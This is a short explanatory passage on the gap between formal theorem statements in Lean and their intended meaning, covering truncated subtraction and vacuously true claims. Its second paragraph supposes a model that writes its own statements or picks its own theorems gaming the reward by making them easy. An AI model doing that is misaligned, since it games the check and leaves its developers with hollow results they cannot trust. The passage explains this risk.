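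The remaining gap is mostly between the formal statement and what people meant by it. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If Mr. V forgets this rule when stating that subtracting a number and adding it back changes nothing, his statement will be false, since 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. A careless statement can also be too easy to prove. No even number above 2 is prime, so Lean will accept a valid but worthless proof of almost any claim about "every even prime above 2".

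A person can usually guard against this by reading the statement, which tends to be much shorter than the proof. The risk grows if the model also writes the statement, because it can earn the reward by making the theorem easier. A checker also doesn't test whether a theorem was worth proving. If a developer let a model choose its theorems and rewarded it for each accepted proof, the model would probably prove many easy theorems.
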